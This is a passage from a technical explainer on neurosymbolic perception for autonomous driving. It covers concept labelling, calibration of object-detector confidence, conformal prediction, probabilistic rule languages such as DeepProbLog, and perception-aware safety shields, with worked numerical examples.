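The remedy can also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models deliberately include a route around the concepts, and that closing it can substantially worsen their answers. Including such a route is understandable when the list of concepts is incomplete, because stripes alone cannot identify every bird. But a designer who does so is choosing better answers over a complete explanation, and readers of the explanation need to know that.

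### Does labelling the concepts solve the problem?

A defender of hybrid systems could reply that engineers should train each concept on its own labels. Object detectors in modular driving stacks usually learn from images in which people have marked the pedestrians and vehicles. A detector trained this way is unlikely to merge pedestrians with red lights, and the published records of the Uber, Cruise and Waymo cases contain no evidence of a reasoning shortcut. The risk may be greater in newer designs that train the intermediate parts to improve the final driving plan, unless engineers also train those parts on object labels.

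Concept labels are the most direct remedy for shortcuts. In the exclusive-or example, one labelled picture of a 0 would rule out the double swap if the network reads each picture separately and treats all 0s alike. In theory, labelling every concept in every possible combination leaves only the intended meaning.

Full coverage is rarely practical. The 21 concepts in BDD-OIA allow 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) combinations, although many would never occur on a road. A flexible network can fit the labels for the combinations it has seen and still assign wrong meanings in others. Processing each object separately makes labels carry over between combinations, but in a street scene, software must first find the objects, and this step can introduce errors.

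The labels also have to be right. In the dashcam experiment, the concept labels improved the concepts for most actions but not for turning left. In many images, the concepts that would justify a left turn were marked as absent, so the network learned to leave them out. Adding concept labels also lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2. That drop is modest given how much more closely the concepts matched their names, but a developer who reports only the action score would see a loss.

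Labelling does not prevent leakage either. Concept bottleneck models normally learn from concept labels and still leak. Accurate concepts also do not guarantee correct rules if the second stage is learned too. The 2026 overview describes a model that must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. If training never includes an even digit followed by an odd one, the model can read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second value from the first. Every training answer is right, but a 4 followed by a 7 gives −1. Concept labels would correct how this model reads the digits, but not necessarily the subtraction.

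### Concepts supplied by vision-language models

Labels can also come from a vision-language model, a network trained on large numbers of images with accompanying text. It can estimate whether a picture shows a "striped chest", so nobody has to label the training images by hand. Marra and colleagues note that concept models trained on these labels may inherit both useful knowledge and semantic mismatches from the pretrained model.

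Some of these concepts are likely to be sound, because a model that has to match millions of pictures with their captions probably needs to distinguish basic colours and shapes. However, the 2026 overview cites recent findings that such models fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Using them as annotators can therefore add many wrong labels, and a network trained on those labels may learn the mistakes.

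Language models can also propose concepts that the images do not contain. In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked for rules to recognise basophils, a type of white blood cell, in microscope images. An earlier method that gave the language model only the class name produced conditions such as "presence of an allergic stimulus". Basophils play a part in allergic reactions, so the phrase sounds medically reasonable, but no picture of a blood cell shows an allergic stimulus. A vision-language model then scores every condition in each image, even those that cannot be seen there, and the rule uses the scores.

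Sinha and colleagues reduced the problem by extracting visual features from a sample of the training images and using them to guide the choice of symbols. One resulting condition was "dark-stained basophilic nuclei", which a person can look for in the picture. Across five sets of images, the method reduced the number of invented symbols by up to 50 percent and improved accuracy by an average of 5 percent over earlier neuro-symbolic methods. About half of the invented symbols remained even in the best case. Checking whether a remaining symbol matches its name requires images that people have labelled, though probably far fewer than it would take to train the network on such labels.

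## Measuring how far a label can be trusted

Engineers can use images that people have labelled to measure how often the network's labels are right, then compare that rate with the network's confidence scores. If the two agree, a score next to pedestrian(obj17) in the log would give a reader a usable estimate of how likely the object is to be a pedestrian.

### Comparing scores with results

A detector is calibrated when its detections with a score of 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other score. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort n checked detections into bins by score, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. For each bin B_m they calculate the average score, conf(B_m), and the share of detections that were right, acc(B_m). The error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each bin:

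ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose one bin holds 1,000 detections with a score of 0.90, of which 780 are correct. The gap between accuracy and score is |0.78 − 0.90| = 0.12. If the whole test has 10,000 detections, this bin adds 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012 to the expected calibration error (ECE). A rule that accepts every label scored above 0.85 would turn all 1,000 detections into facts, and 220 of them would be false.

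*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that because the ECE is an average, it can hide large errors at uncommon scores. If 9,900 detections have a gap of 0.01 and the other 100 have a gap of 0.50, the ECE is about 0.015. A low ECE also doesn't mean the scores are informative. If 70 percent of detections are correct, a network that gives every detection a score of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate correct labels from incorrect ones.

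The standard repair is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide every raw score z by the same number T before applying softmax: p(class i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). With T = 2, the raw scores of obj17 give 0.57 for pedestrian, 0.35 for bicycle and 0.08 for debris, instead of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. This lowers the network's confidence without changing the order of the classes. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes choosing the T that makes the correct answers most probable on labelled examples not used for training. Two related methods are more flexible. Platt scaling also shifts the raw scores up or down, and isotonic regression replaces each score using a step-shaped curve that never falls.

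### Why detectors are harder to calibrate

A classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong. A detector also decides how many objects there are and where, so engineers first have to settle what counts as a correct detection. A common rule requires the right class and an overlap of more than 0.5 with the true box. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two boxes that overlap their objects by 0.74 and 0.48. Only the first counts as correct, so a score calibrated to this rule does not show how well a box fits.

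Some measures therefore include location. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a camera detector on nuScenes, a collection of urban driving scenes. The detector's calibration error was 0.086 when a detection only had to be close enough to a real object, but 0.272 when a detection scored lower the further its centre was from the true one. The braking rule R1 needs an accurate position as well as a correct label, because in_path(obj17) depends on where the object is.

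The measured calibration error also depends on the threshold below which the software discards boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, and the one with the highest calibration error at a threshold of 0.30 had the lowest at 0.70. A published figure is therefore of little use for judging a car unless the test used the car's own threshold. The test should also use the scores that reach the rules. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the processing steps after one network changed its object scores from too low to too high.

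The most serious difficulty is that the ECE counts only detections, so a person the detector missed belongs to no bin. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. The detector YOLO11m found 55 percent of people on clear days but only 36 percent at night, and its overall accuracy (mAP50, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.68 to 0.32. Yet its calibration error improved, from 0.021 to 0.014. Another detector, DETR, got worse at both detection and calibration, with its calibration error rising from 0.44 to 0.58.

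Lowering the threshold recovers only some of the missing objects. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) kept every box that the detector YOLOv8x scored at 0.001 or more, and between 11 and 18 percent of the objects still had no matching box.

Rule R2, which keeps the car's speed if nobody is in its path, needs a different number, the probability that a region is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that object detectors do not give this probability, so it cannot be recalibrated. Multiplying the probabilities for single pixels gives a result that is too low, because it treats pixels as independent when neighbouring pixels are usually empty together. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 0.999 chance of being empty, the product is only 0.37. A correction fitted to regions of one size reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002,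 but it barely helped for regions of other sizes.

### New weather and new places

A calibration curve describes the data used to fit it. Kuzucu and colleagues showed this with a detector for everyday photographs whose calibration error was 0.128. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.013 when they fitted it to images from the same collection, but raised the error to 0.142 when they fitted it to a different collection.

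Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted several corrections on ordinary nuScenes scenes, then applied them to versions of the scenes with ten kinds of simulated disturbance. The table gives the calibration errors for their camera detector.

| Correction | Ordinary scenes | Disturbed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| Temperature scaling, one T for all classes | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Isotonic regression, separately for each class | 0.030 | 0.074 |
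| The same, with a measure of familiarity | 0.030 | 0.072 |

Separate curves for each class reduced the error far more than a single temperature did. They still helped in the disturbed scenes, but the error there was more than twice as large, so a score that engineers had checked on ordinary scenes was less reliable in bad conditions.

The familiarity measure in the last row compares the network's internal representation of an object with those of correctly detected objects from training. The less familiar the object, the more the method can lower its score. The measure made little difference in the disturbed scenes. It helped more when the researchers trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it reduced the error of isotonic regression from 0.051 to 0.036.

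New conditions can also make scores too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model on BDD100K to estimate the probability that a detected box contains a real object. On other images from BDD100K, its calibration error was only 0.0011. In fog scenes from DAWN, a set of real traffic images in bad weather, 17 percent of the boxes that it rated at about 9 percent contained a real object. An engineer who assumed that bad weather makes networks overconfident would have lowered these scores and made them less accurate.

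Confidence scores are often useful even when they are wrong as probabilities. In *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 13 datasets to examine seven models that reconstruct the shape of a scene from images. The models' confidence ranked their errors quite well, but in the median case the actual errors were at least 2.4 times as large as the confidence implied. Scores like these can help someone decide which labels to check first, but not estimate how many labels will be false.

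### Noise and lack of knowledge

A score near 0.5 can have two different causes. In heavy rain, the image may not contain enough information to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training would not remove it. A network may also give a score near 0.5 to a person in a carnival costume in bright daylight because its training images contained no such costumes. This is epistemic uncertainty, which better training data could reduce. Both are reasons to slow down. Another sensor may help with the rain, but only the engineers can fix the gap in the training data.

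A single score does not separate these causes, so researchers check whether several networks agree. To build an ensemble, they train the same design several times from different random starting points. Suppose six such networks all score the shape in the rain 0.5 for pedestrian, but three score the person in costume 0.9 and the other three 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the disagreement in the second suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with one network by processing the same image several times, with a different random selection of the network's parts switched off each time.

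Both methods require a lot of computation in a moving car. Taylor and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per image for YOLOv8x on a laptop's graphics processor. Six consecutive passes would take about 0.9 to 1.0 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 14 to 15 metres. A car's computer may be much faster, and it can run passes in parallel, but six passes still require about six times as much computation as one.

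Beemelmanns and colleagues found that neither a six-network ensemble nor dropout sampling improved on a single camera detector. Calibration error was 0.091 for the ensemble and 0.095 for dropout sampling, compared with 0.086 for the single detector without any correction. Accuracy fell from 38.3 to 33.2 for the ensemble and 36.9 for dropout, on a scale from 0 to 100. The software had to match boxes from different passes that showed the same object, and in crowded scenes it often merged boxes from neighbouring objects. Twelve dropout passes gave no better results than six.

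That comparison used ordinary scenes, so it does not show how well disagreement reveals unfamiliar objects. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, argued that the usual tests of how well detectors flag unfamiliar objects had serious flaws. Disagreement also has a limit in principle, because networks that learned from the same images can share the same gap. All six might confidently label the runner pictured on a van "pedestrian".

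Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, prefer to estimate the noise. A trained network can do this in a single pass, and earlier work linked the estimates to distance, poor image quality and partly hidden objects. They add that lack of knowledge matters less for single predictions once a model is well trained. That is reasonable for familiar scenes, but not for unfamiliar objects, because the model was not well trained on them.

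### A set of labels with a known error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any network and treats the network's scores as raw material, whether or not they are calibrated. A simple version has four steps:

1. Engineers take 999 detected objects that they did not use for training and whose true classes they know.
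2. They give each object a calibration score, which is 1 minus the network's confidence in the true class. If the network gave a real pedestrian 0.95 for "pedestrian", the calibration score is 0.05. A higher score means a worse prediction.
3. They choose an error rate α and sort the n calibration scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off, or quantile, is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 objects and an error rate of 5 percent, this is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so they take the 950th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.60.
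4. For a new object, the set contains every class for which 1 minus the confidence is at most 0.60, which means every class with a confidence of at least 0.40.

The man in daylight, who scored 0.99 for pedestrian, gets the set {pedestrian}. The shape in heavy rain, which scored 0.51 for pedestrian and 0.49 for bicycle, gets {pedestrian, bicycle}. If the log recorded these sets, a reader could tell the two objects apart, but the rules would need a way to act on two possible classes.

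The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new object comes from the same source as the other 999, its calibration score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The score therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of being among the 950 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the true class. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the sets are larger and less useful. The method of building the sets also affects their size. On the driving dataset KITTI, with an error rate of 1 percent, Ries and colleagues obtained an average of 3.46 classes per set with one method and 1.77 with another. With both methods, the sets contained the true class more than 99 percent of the time.

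Conformal prediction can also put margins around a bounding box. Ries and colleagues allowed an error rate of 10 percent for each of a box's four coordinates, which guarantees that at least 60 percent of boxes have all four within their margins. On three driving datasets, the actual share was 69 to 75 percent. Scaling the margins by the estimated noise made the boxes tighter. On KITTI, their average overlap with the true boxes rose from 75.0 to 80.4 percent, but the share of fully covered boxes fell from 75 to 72 percent.

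### What the guarantee leaves open

The 95 percent is an average over all comparable objects and does not apply to each class. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 objects are cars and 100 are pedestrians. If the sets contain the true class for 891 cars and 59 pedestrians, the total is 950 and the guarantee holds, even though the sets omit the true class for 41 percent of the pedestrians. Engineers can calibrate each class separately, but this requires enough examples of each. With an error rate of 5 percent and fewer than 19 calibration examples of a class, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. The method can then meet the guarantee only by including that class in every set.

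The guarantee also averages over the collections of calibration examples that engineers might have gathered, but a car uses one fixed collection, which may be an unlucky one. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) therefore raises the quantile level, which is 0.95 for an error rate of 5 percent, by √(ln(1/β)/2N), where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted risk of an unlucky collection. With 999 examples and β = 0.05, the level rises by about 0.039 to 0.989, so engineers would use roughly the 988th smallest score as the cut-off instead of the 950th. This makes the sets larger.

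All of this assumes that the order of the data carries no information, so any calibration example could have swapped places with the new object. Driving data often violate this assumption. A minute of video can contain 999 images, but if they all show the same five pedestrians in the same light, they provide far less evidence than 999 separate encounters. When Taylor and colleagues split their images into calibration and test halves, they kept near-duplicates in the same half, because testing on images almost identical to the calibration images would have made the results look too good.

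Weather also breaks the assumption, because it persists from one image to the next. Even if only 2 percent of the calibration images show fog, a car that drives into fog faces it in every image for many minutes. Taylor and colleagues measured the effect with a conformal method that sets the detector's threshold so that it misses at most 20 percent of objects on average. With the threshold that met this limit on clear days in BDD100K, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. On DAWN, with a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25 percent in fog.

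Separate thresholds for each condition restored the limit everywhere, but the number of false alarms varied widely. The thresholds produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in bad weather on DAWN and 43 to 117 at night on BDD100K, too many for a car to brake for each one. The night result therefore reflects the detector more than the conformal method, because the detector lacked the information to find 80 percent of the objects without also reporting many that did not exist.

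For this reason, reports of success under new conditions need careful reading. Ries and colleagues took a detector trained on BDD100K and tested it on CODA, a different driving dataset. Their box margins covered 69 to 72 percent of the objects there, almost as high a share as on BDD100K. But they calibrated the margins on other images from CODA, so the data was new to the network but not to the conformal step. The experiment therefore shows that recalibration works when labelled examples from the new conditions are available, which they are not for a car that meets those conditions for the first time.

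### Groups of inputs with many errors

Engineers can check night and fog separately because they know in advance that these conditions matter. Other weak spots are harder to guess, and averages hide them. If a detector is wrong about half of all people in wheelchairs, but they make up only 1 in 1,000 detections, these errors add 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate.

Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera's *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery* describes them with logical rules that people can read. The researchers trained a detector on computer-generated pictures of vehicles, deliberately making some types rare. They described each picture by its contents, marked whether the detector had made a mistake, and had three programs learn rules that separated the hard pictures from the easy ones. At first the detector found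 80 percent of the vehicles in the class "urban bicycle". Adding training pictures chosen with the help of the rules raised this to 94 percent. A second search traced most of the remaining trouble to utility bikes facing north. Adding 500 pictures of those raised the figure to 98 percent, though two other classes lost one percentage point each.

The generator of these pictures supplied exact descriptions of their contents. For a second test on real photographs, the researchers used a vision-language model to write the descriptions and corrected them by hand. Someone has to do the same work for street scenes. A search can only find groups that the descriptions mention, so a rule cannot include the direction of a bicycle if no description records it.

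A group of objects can also have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a detector is wrong 5 percent of the time everywhere, and engineers examine 1,000 separate groups of 20 objects. About 16 of these groups will have an error rate of 20 percent or more. Engineers therefore need to confirm a group's high error rate on new images before they retrain the network or write a special rule.

A suspicious group may even reveal mistakes in the reference labels. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool that lets experts explore such groups, found 13 for a car detector. The group with the most missed cars came mainly from streets where cars overlapped, and the likely cause was poor labelling by people. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a search method and a benchmark, GESD, for testing whether search methods find groups that matter. For the benchmark, experts marked real detector failures object by object.

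In systems that work with people, labels can be checked separately for each person. Jamalifard, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic System for Interpretable Multimodal Physiological Signals Integration*, built a hybrid system that detects fatigue from eye movements and brain activity using four named concepts, such as gaze stability. For each of 18 participants, they measured how strongly the concepts correlated with whether that person was actually alert or tired. This measure, which they call concept fidelity, had a correlation of 0.843 with the system's accuracy for the same person. An auditor could use it to identify people for whom the system does not work. But it compares the concepts with the person's actual state, not with an independent measurement of something like gaze stability, so it cannot show that a concept means what its name says. It also requires labelled data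 from each person.

### A score from the same opaque network

A sceptic could object that none of this makes the label less opaque, and that scores only add more unexplained numbers to the log. The line pedestrian(obj17) and its score of 0.90 both come from a network that nobody can follow step by step. A second model that checks the first would need its own check, and so on without end.

The objection would succeed if people had to trust the score because of how the network computed it. But people can judge a score by its past agreement with the world, just as they can judge a label. They collect detections with a score of 0.90, look at what was really there, and count. The regress ends with the count, which does not come from the network. People can also repeat it for each condition, as in this invented example:

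| Condition | Checked detections with a score of 0.90 | Correct | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1,000 | 90% | ±1.9 points |
| Night | 1,000 | 78% | ±2.6 points |
| Fog | 50 | 78% | ±11.5 points |

The margins are approximately 95 percent, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p of n independent detections. A reader who knows that obj17 appeared at night can replace the network's 0.90 with 0.78. In fog, the label is probably right between two thirds and nine tenths of the time.

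This reply depends on the counts, which are often too small where errors are rare or conditions unusual. To show with 95 percent confidence that a label is wrong less than once in 100,000 times, engineers would need about 300,000 independent checks without an error. For a condition that nobody has tested, there is no count. Retraining also makes the old counts unreliable, because they describe a network that the car no longer uses. The person counting can also be wrong, as the poorly labelled street scenes show.

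The software may also rely on an opaque network to choose which row to use. To use the row for fog, it has to know that there is fog, which is another label. Taylor and colleagues needed the weather condition to choose the right threshold, but their camera-based estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions. Engineers can check such an estimator against outcomes too, or use a separate source such as a weather service, but if the weather condition is wrong, the software will attach the wrong reliability figure to an otherwise well-documented label.

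Even with perfect counts, a label belongs to many groups. Suppose obj17 is a crouching person at night near a crosswalk. Labels scored 0.90 might be right 78 percent of the time at night, 60 percent for crouching people and 95 percent near crosswalks. The narrowest group, crouching people at night near crosswalks, fits the case best but may contain only three examples. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) covers only five properties but has the same problem. The properties are the score and the position, width and height of the box. Dividing each into five ranges gives 5⁵ = 3,125 cells, and each cell needs its own examples. Someone has to choose which group to use, and that choice can change the figure for obj17 from 60 to 95 percent.

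Scoring each label's reliability cannot reveal a missed object while the car is driving, because a missed object has no log entry to score. Engineers can measure afterwards that a detector misses, for example, 20 percent of pedestrians at night, and they can attach that figure to every night drive, but the figure does not identify which pedestrians were missed.

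## Carrying doubt about labels through the rules

A well-tested score is of little use if a threshold discards it before the rules run. Some rule languages avoid this by keeping a probability with each uncertain fact and calculating the probability of each conclusion.

### Adding up possible worlds

DeepProbLog, the language that Manhaeve and colleagues tested on handwritten digits, treats each label as a random variable. The network's softmax scores become the probabilities of the classes, exactly one of which is true. Choosing a value for every uncertain fact gives a set of facts F, known as a possible world. The weight of a world, P(F), is the product of the probabilities of its choices. The probability of a conclusion a is the total weight of the worlds from which the rules R derive it:

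P(a) = Σ P(F), over all F for which F, R ⊢ a

Suppose obj17 scores 0.38 for vehicle, 0.32 for bicycle and 0.30 for pedestrian, and has a 0.80 chance of being in the car's path. The rules count pedestrians and people on bicycles as unprotected road users, and derive hazard(x) when x is an unprotected road user in the path. There are six possible worlds, because obj17 can have any of the three labels and be either in the path or out of it.

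| Class | In the path | Weight | hazard(obj17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle | yes | 0.304 | no |
| vehicle | no | 0.076 | no |
| bicycle | yes | 0.256 | yes |
| bicycle | no | 0.064 | no |
| pedestrian | yes | 0.240 | yes |
| pedestrian | no | 0.060 | no |

The probability of a hazard is 0.256 + 0.240 = 0.496. Software that keeps only the top label would assert vehicle(obj17) and derive no hazard, even though the probability of an unprotected road user is 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62. "Vehicle" ranks first because that 0.62 is divided between "bicycle" and "pedestrian", which this rule treats the same. With a threshold of 0.5, no class would pass and obj17 would be missing from the facts.

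DeepProbLog selects the rules relevant to the question, rewrites them as a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, so it does not have to list the worlds one by one. Here the formula is "(bicycle or pedestrian) and in the path", and the circuit computes (0.32 + 0.30) × 0.80.

### Choosing an action

Choosing an action from a probability requires deciding how bad each mistake would be. The table uses invented penalties for these mistakes and assumes that obj17 is certainly in the path, so the probability of a hazard is 0.62.

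| Action | Cost if vehicle (0.38) | Cost if unprotected (0.62) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 100 | 62.0 |
| Slow down | 5 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Brake hard | 30 | 5 | 14.5 |

The top label, "vehicle", might trigger a rule that keeps the car's speed because vehicles usually continue along their lane, as Uber's software assumed in Tempe. But slowing down has by far the lowest expected loss. With these losses, it is better than keeping speed whenever the probability of an unprotected road user exceeds about 0.05. Hard braking becomes the best choice only above about 0.83, because it risks a collision from behind.

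A probability threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Acting only when a probability exceeds 0.5 means treating a false alarm and a missed person as equally bad. Someone could object that explicit numbers for these harms are arbitrary, and that no engineer should put a number on an injury, but writing the numbers down lets a regulator or a safety engineer see the judgment and dispute it.

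### Errors that happen together

The weight of a world is a product only because DeepProbLog treats its basic random choices as independent. Suppose a camera misses an object in one image out of ten. If misses are independent, the chance of missing it in three images in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the misses always happen together, the chance is 0.1, a hundred times as high. Independence is a poor assumption for images taken a fraction of a second apart, because they share the same light, distance and obstructions.

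Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose low sun affects 5 percent of encounters, and the camera misses 90 percent of objects per image in those encounters and 5.8 percent in the rest. The overall miss rate is still about 0.1. The chance of three misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ ≈ 0.037, which is 37 times what it would be if misses were independent between images.

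Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that symbolic concepts in neurosymbolic AI must be independent. DeepProbLog's basic choices are independent, but its rules can link several labels to a shared cause. For example, a programmer could add low_sun as a random fact and make the miss rate depend on it. This works only for causes that someone has thought of and measured. Without that knowledge, a miss rate of 0.1 implies only that the chance of three misses is between 0 and 0.1.

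A programmer can also make labels independent by accident. If the program declares "bicycle" and "pedestrian" as separate yes-or-no facts, it allows worlds in which obj17 is both. It then calculates the chance of an unprotected road user as 1 − 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.524 instead of 0.62.

### An explanation from the calculation

The same calculation can produce an explanation that includes a list of the worlds that contributed most to the conclusion. For hazard(obj17), a bicycle in the path accounts for 52 percent of the total and a pedestrian in the path for 48 percent. An ordinary rule log would have contained neither, because the software would have asserted only "vehicle".

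The other part is how much the conclusion changes when a label's probability changes. Moving 0.10 of probability from "vehicle" to "pedestrian" raises the probability of a hazard by 0.08, but moving 0.10 from "bicycle" to "pedestrian" does not change it. An investigator can therefore see that doubt about "vehicle" had a large effect on this conclusion and that confusion between a bicycle and a pedestrian had none.

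Manhaeve and colleagues calculate these sensitivities to train the network. In one of their examples, a player wins if either of two coins shows heads or if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The network gives the first coin a 0.9 chance of heads and the second a 0.2 chance, and the ball is equally likely to be red or blue. The chance of winning is 0.96. Its sensitivity is 0.4 to the first coin, 0.05 to the second and 0.08 to the ball. The first coin matters most because, if it shows tails, the player often has no other way to win.

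After an accident, people usually ask conditional questions, such as how likely it is that a pedestrian was present given that the car braked. The answer is a ratio, Q = P(q and e) / P(e), where q is the conclusion and e the evidence. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *DeepSWIP*, derive how it responds to the probability p of one label:

∂Q/∂p = [∂P(q and e)/∂p − Q × ∂P(e)/∂p] / P(e)

Dividing by P(e) can magnify small errors when the evidence is rare. Suppose a car brakes hard only for a pedestrian or because of a sensor fault, and each has an independent probability of 0.01. Given that the car braked, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.01/0.0199 ≈ 0.50. If the pedestrian's probability should have been 0.02, the answer is 0.67, so an input error of 0.01 shifts the output by 0.17. If both probabilities had been 0.30, the same error would have shifted the output by only about 0.01. Hard braking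 is rare, so investigators will often be in the first situation.

*DeepSWIP* also answers questions about what would have happened if a fact had been different, which separates conclusions that depended on the fact from those that merely occurred alongside it. In its traffic example, a network gives a 0.70 chance that cars are queueing. Rain and roadworks together cause an incident, and either a queue or an incident causes congestion. Congestion delays traffic, while an incident makes it reroute. If someone observes congestion in the rain and asks what would have happened without the congestion, the chance of a delay drops to zero. The chance of rerouting is about 0.14, because rerouting depends on the incident, and removing the congestion does not remove its possible causes.

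### Degrees of possibility

Baaj and Marquis (2025), in *П-NeSy*, argue that a single probability distribution represents randomness better than it represents ignorance. Their system converts the network's probabilities into degrees of possibility, with the most likely class set to 1. If a network reads a digit as 0 with probability 0.9 and as 1 with probability 0.1, the degrees are 1 and 0.1. The possibility of a statement is the highest degree among the cases that make it true. Its necessity, or certainty, is 1 minus the possibility that the statement is false, so the reading "0" has a necessity of 1 minus 0.1, or 0.9.

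One standard conversion that gives this result assigns each class the total probability of all classes that are no more likely than itself. For obj17, this gives 1 for vehicle, 0.62 for bicycle and 0.30 for pedestrian. "Unprotected road user" then has a possibility of 0.62 and a necessity of 0, because "vehicle" remains fully possible. Possibility and necessity are upper and lower limits on probability, so the probability of an unprotected road user could be anywhere from 0 to 0.62. With the costs above, the best action is to keep speed if that probability is 0 and to slow down if it is 0.62, so the designer still has to decide how cautious the car should be.

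The rules in *П-NeSy* can be uncertain too. Each has a parameter r, which makes "if p then q" certain to degree 1 − r, and a parameter s, which does the same for "if not p then not q". If p is certain to degree 0.9 and r is 0.2, then q is certain to degree 0.8, the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2. Baaj and Marquis contrast this with DeepProbLog, whose rules are certain, although a programmer can get a similar effect by adding a random fact to a rule's conditions.

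Taking minima and maxima makes inference fast, with a running time that grows only polynomially with the number of rules. But the resulting degrees of certainty do not behave like probabilities. A chain of ten rules, each certain to degree 0.8, gives a conclusion certain to degree 0.8, while ten independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.8 all succeed only 11 percent of the time. A degree of 0.8 also does not mean that a conclusion will be right 80 percent of the time, so engineers cannot check it with the simple counts they use for calibration.

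### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Both methods treat a network's scores as exact. Engineers can instead estimate perception's error rates from labelled data and keep the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of examples. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, count how often perception gives each output in each true state and compute a confidence interval for every rate. They use these intervals in a shield that allows an action only if its probability of being safe stays above a chosen threshold for every set of rates within the intervals.

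In their worked example, a system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability b of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Perception then gives an output that occurs with probability w₁ in state 1, between 0.7 and 0.9, and with probability w₂ in state 2, between 0.2 and 0.4. Bayes' rule updates the probability of state 1 to

b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂)

The lowest result is 0.28/0.52 ≈ 0.538, with b = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4. The highest is 0.54/0.62 ≈ 0.871, with b = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold is 0.6, the shield blocks it because the lowest result is below the threshold. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.727 and allow the action.

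Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches on TaxiNet, a simulated task in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. A run failed if the aircraft strayed too far or turned too much, and got stuck if the shield blocked every action. They ran each combination 200 times, for 20 steps per run, using the threshold at which that shield had the fewest failures. They either drew perception's error rates at random from the intervals or chose them to cause as many failures as possible.

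| Error rates | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53.0% |
| Random | Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Worst found | Intervals | 27.0% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Worst found | Single estimates | 37.5% | 14.0% | 48.5% |

The intervals reduced failures by about ten percentage points in both cases. But under the worst error rates, they also reduced completed runs, because the shield blocked many actions that would have been safe. Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens when the vehicle gets stuck. An aircraft on a quiet taxiway can stop and call a person, but stopping may be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

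The formal guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest. If each step is safe with probability 0.95, the guaranteed probability of 20 safe steps is only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The guarantee also requires the true error rates to lie within the intervals, and heavy fog could push them outside. The method also requires a lot of computation, which was practical for TaxiNet, with 16 states, and for a task with 50 states, but not for tasks with 82 and 344.

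### Guarantees that assume a limit on perception error

Rules can also handle doubt through conformal prediction, which replaces a single label with a set of possible labels. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) allow an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The set for the shape in heavy rain was {pedestrian, bicycle}, so the car could take only actions that are safe for both.

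Taken literally, this rule fails when the set of possible classes is empty. In the earlier example of conformal prediction, the set contained every class with a confidence of at least 0.40, so obj17 would get an empty set if its scores were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. Every action is trivially safe for all members of an empty set, so the shield would allow any action just when confidence in the label is lowest. Engineers need a separate rule that treats an empty set as a reason for caution.

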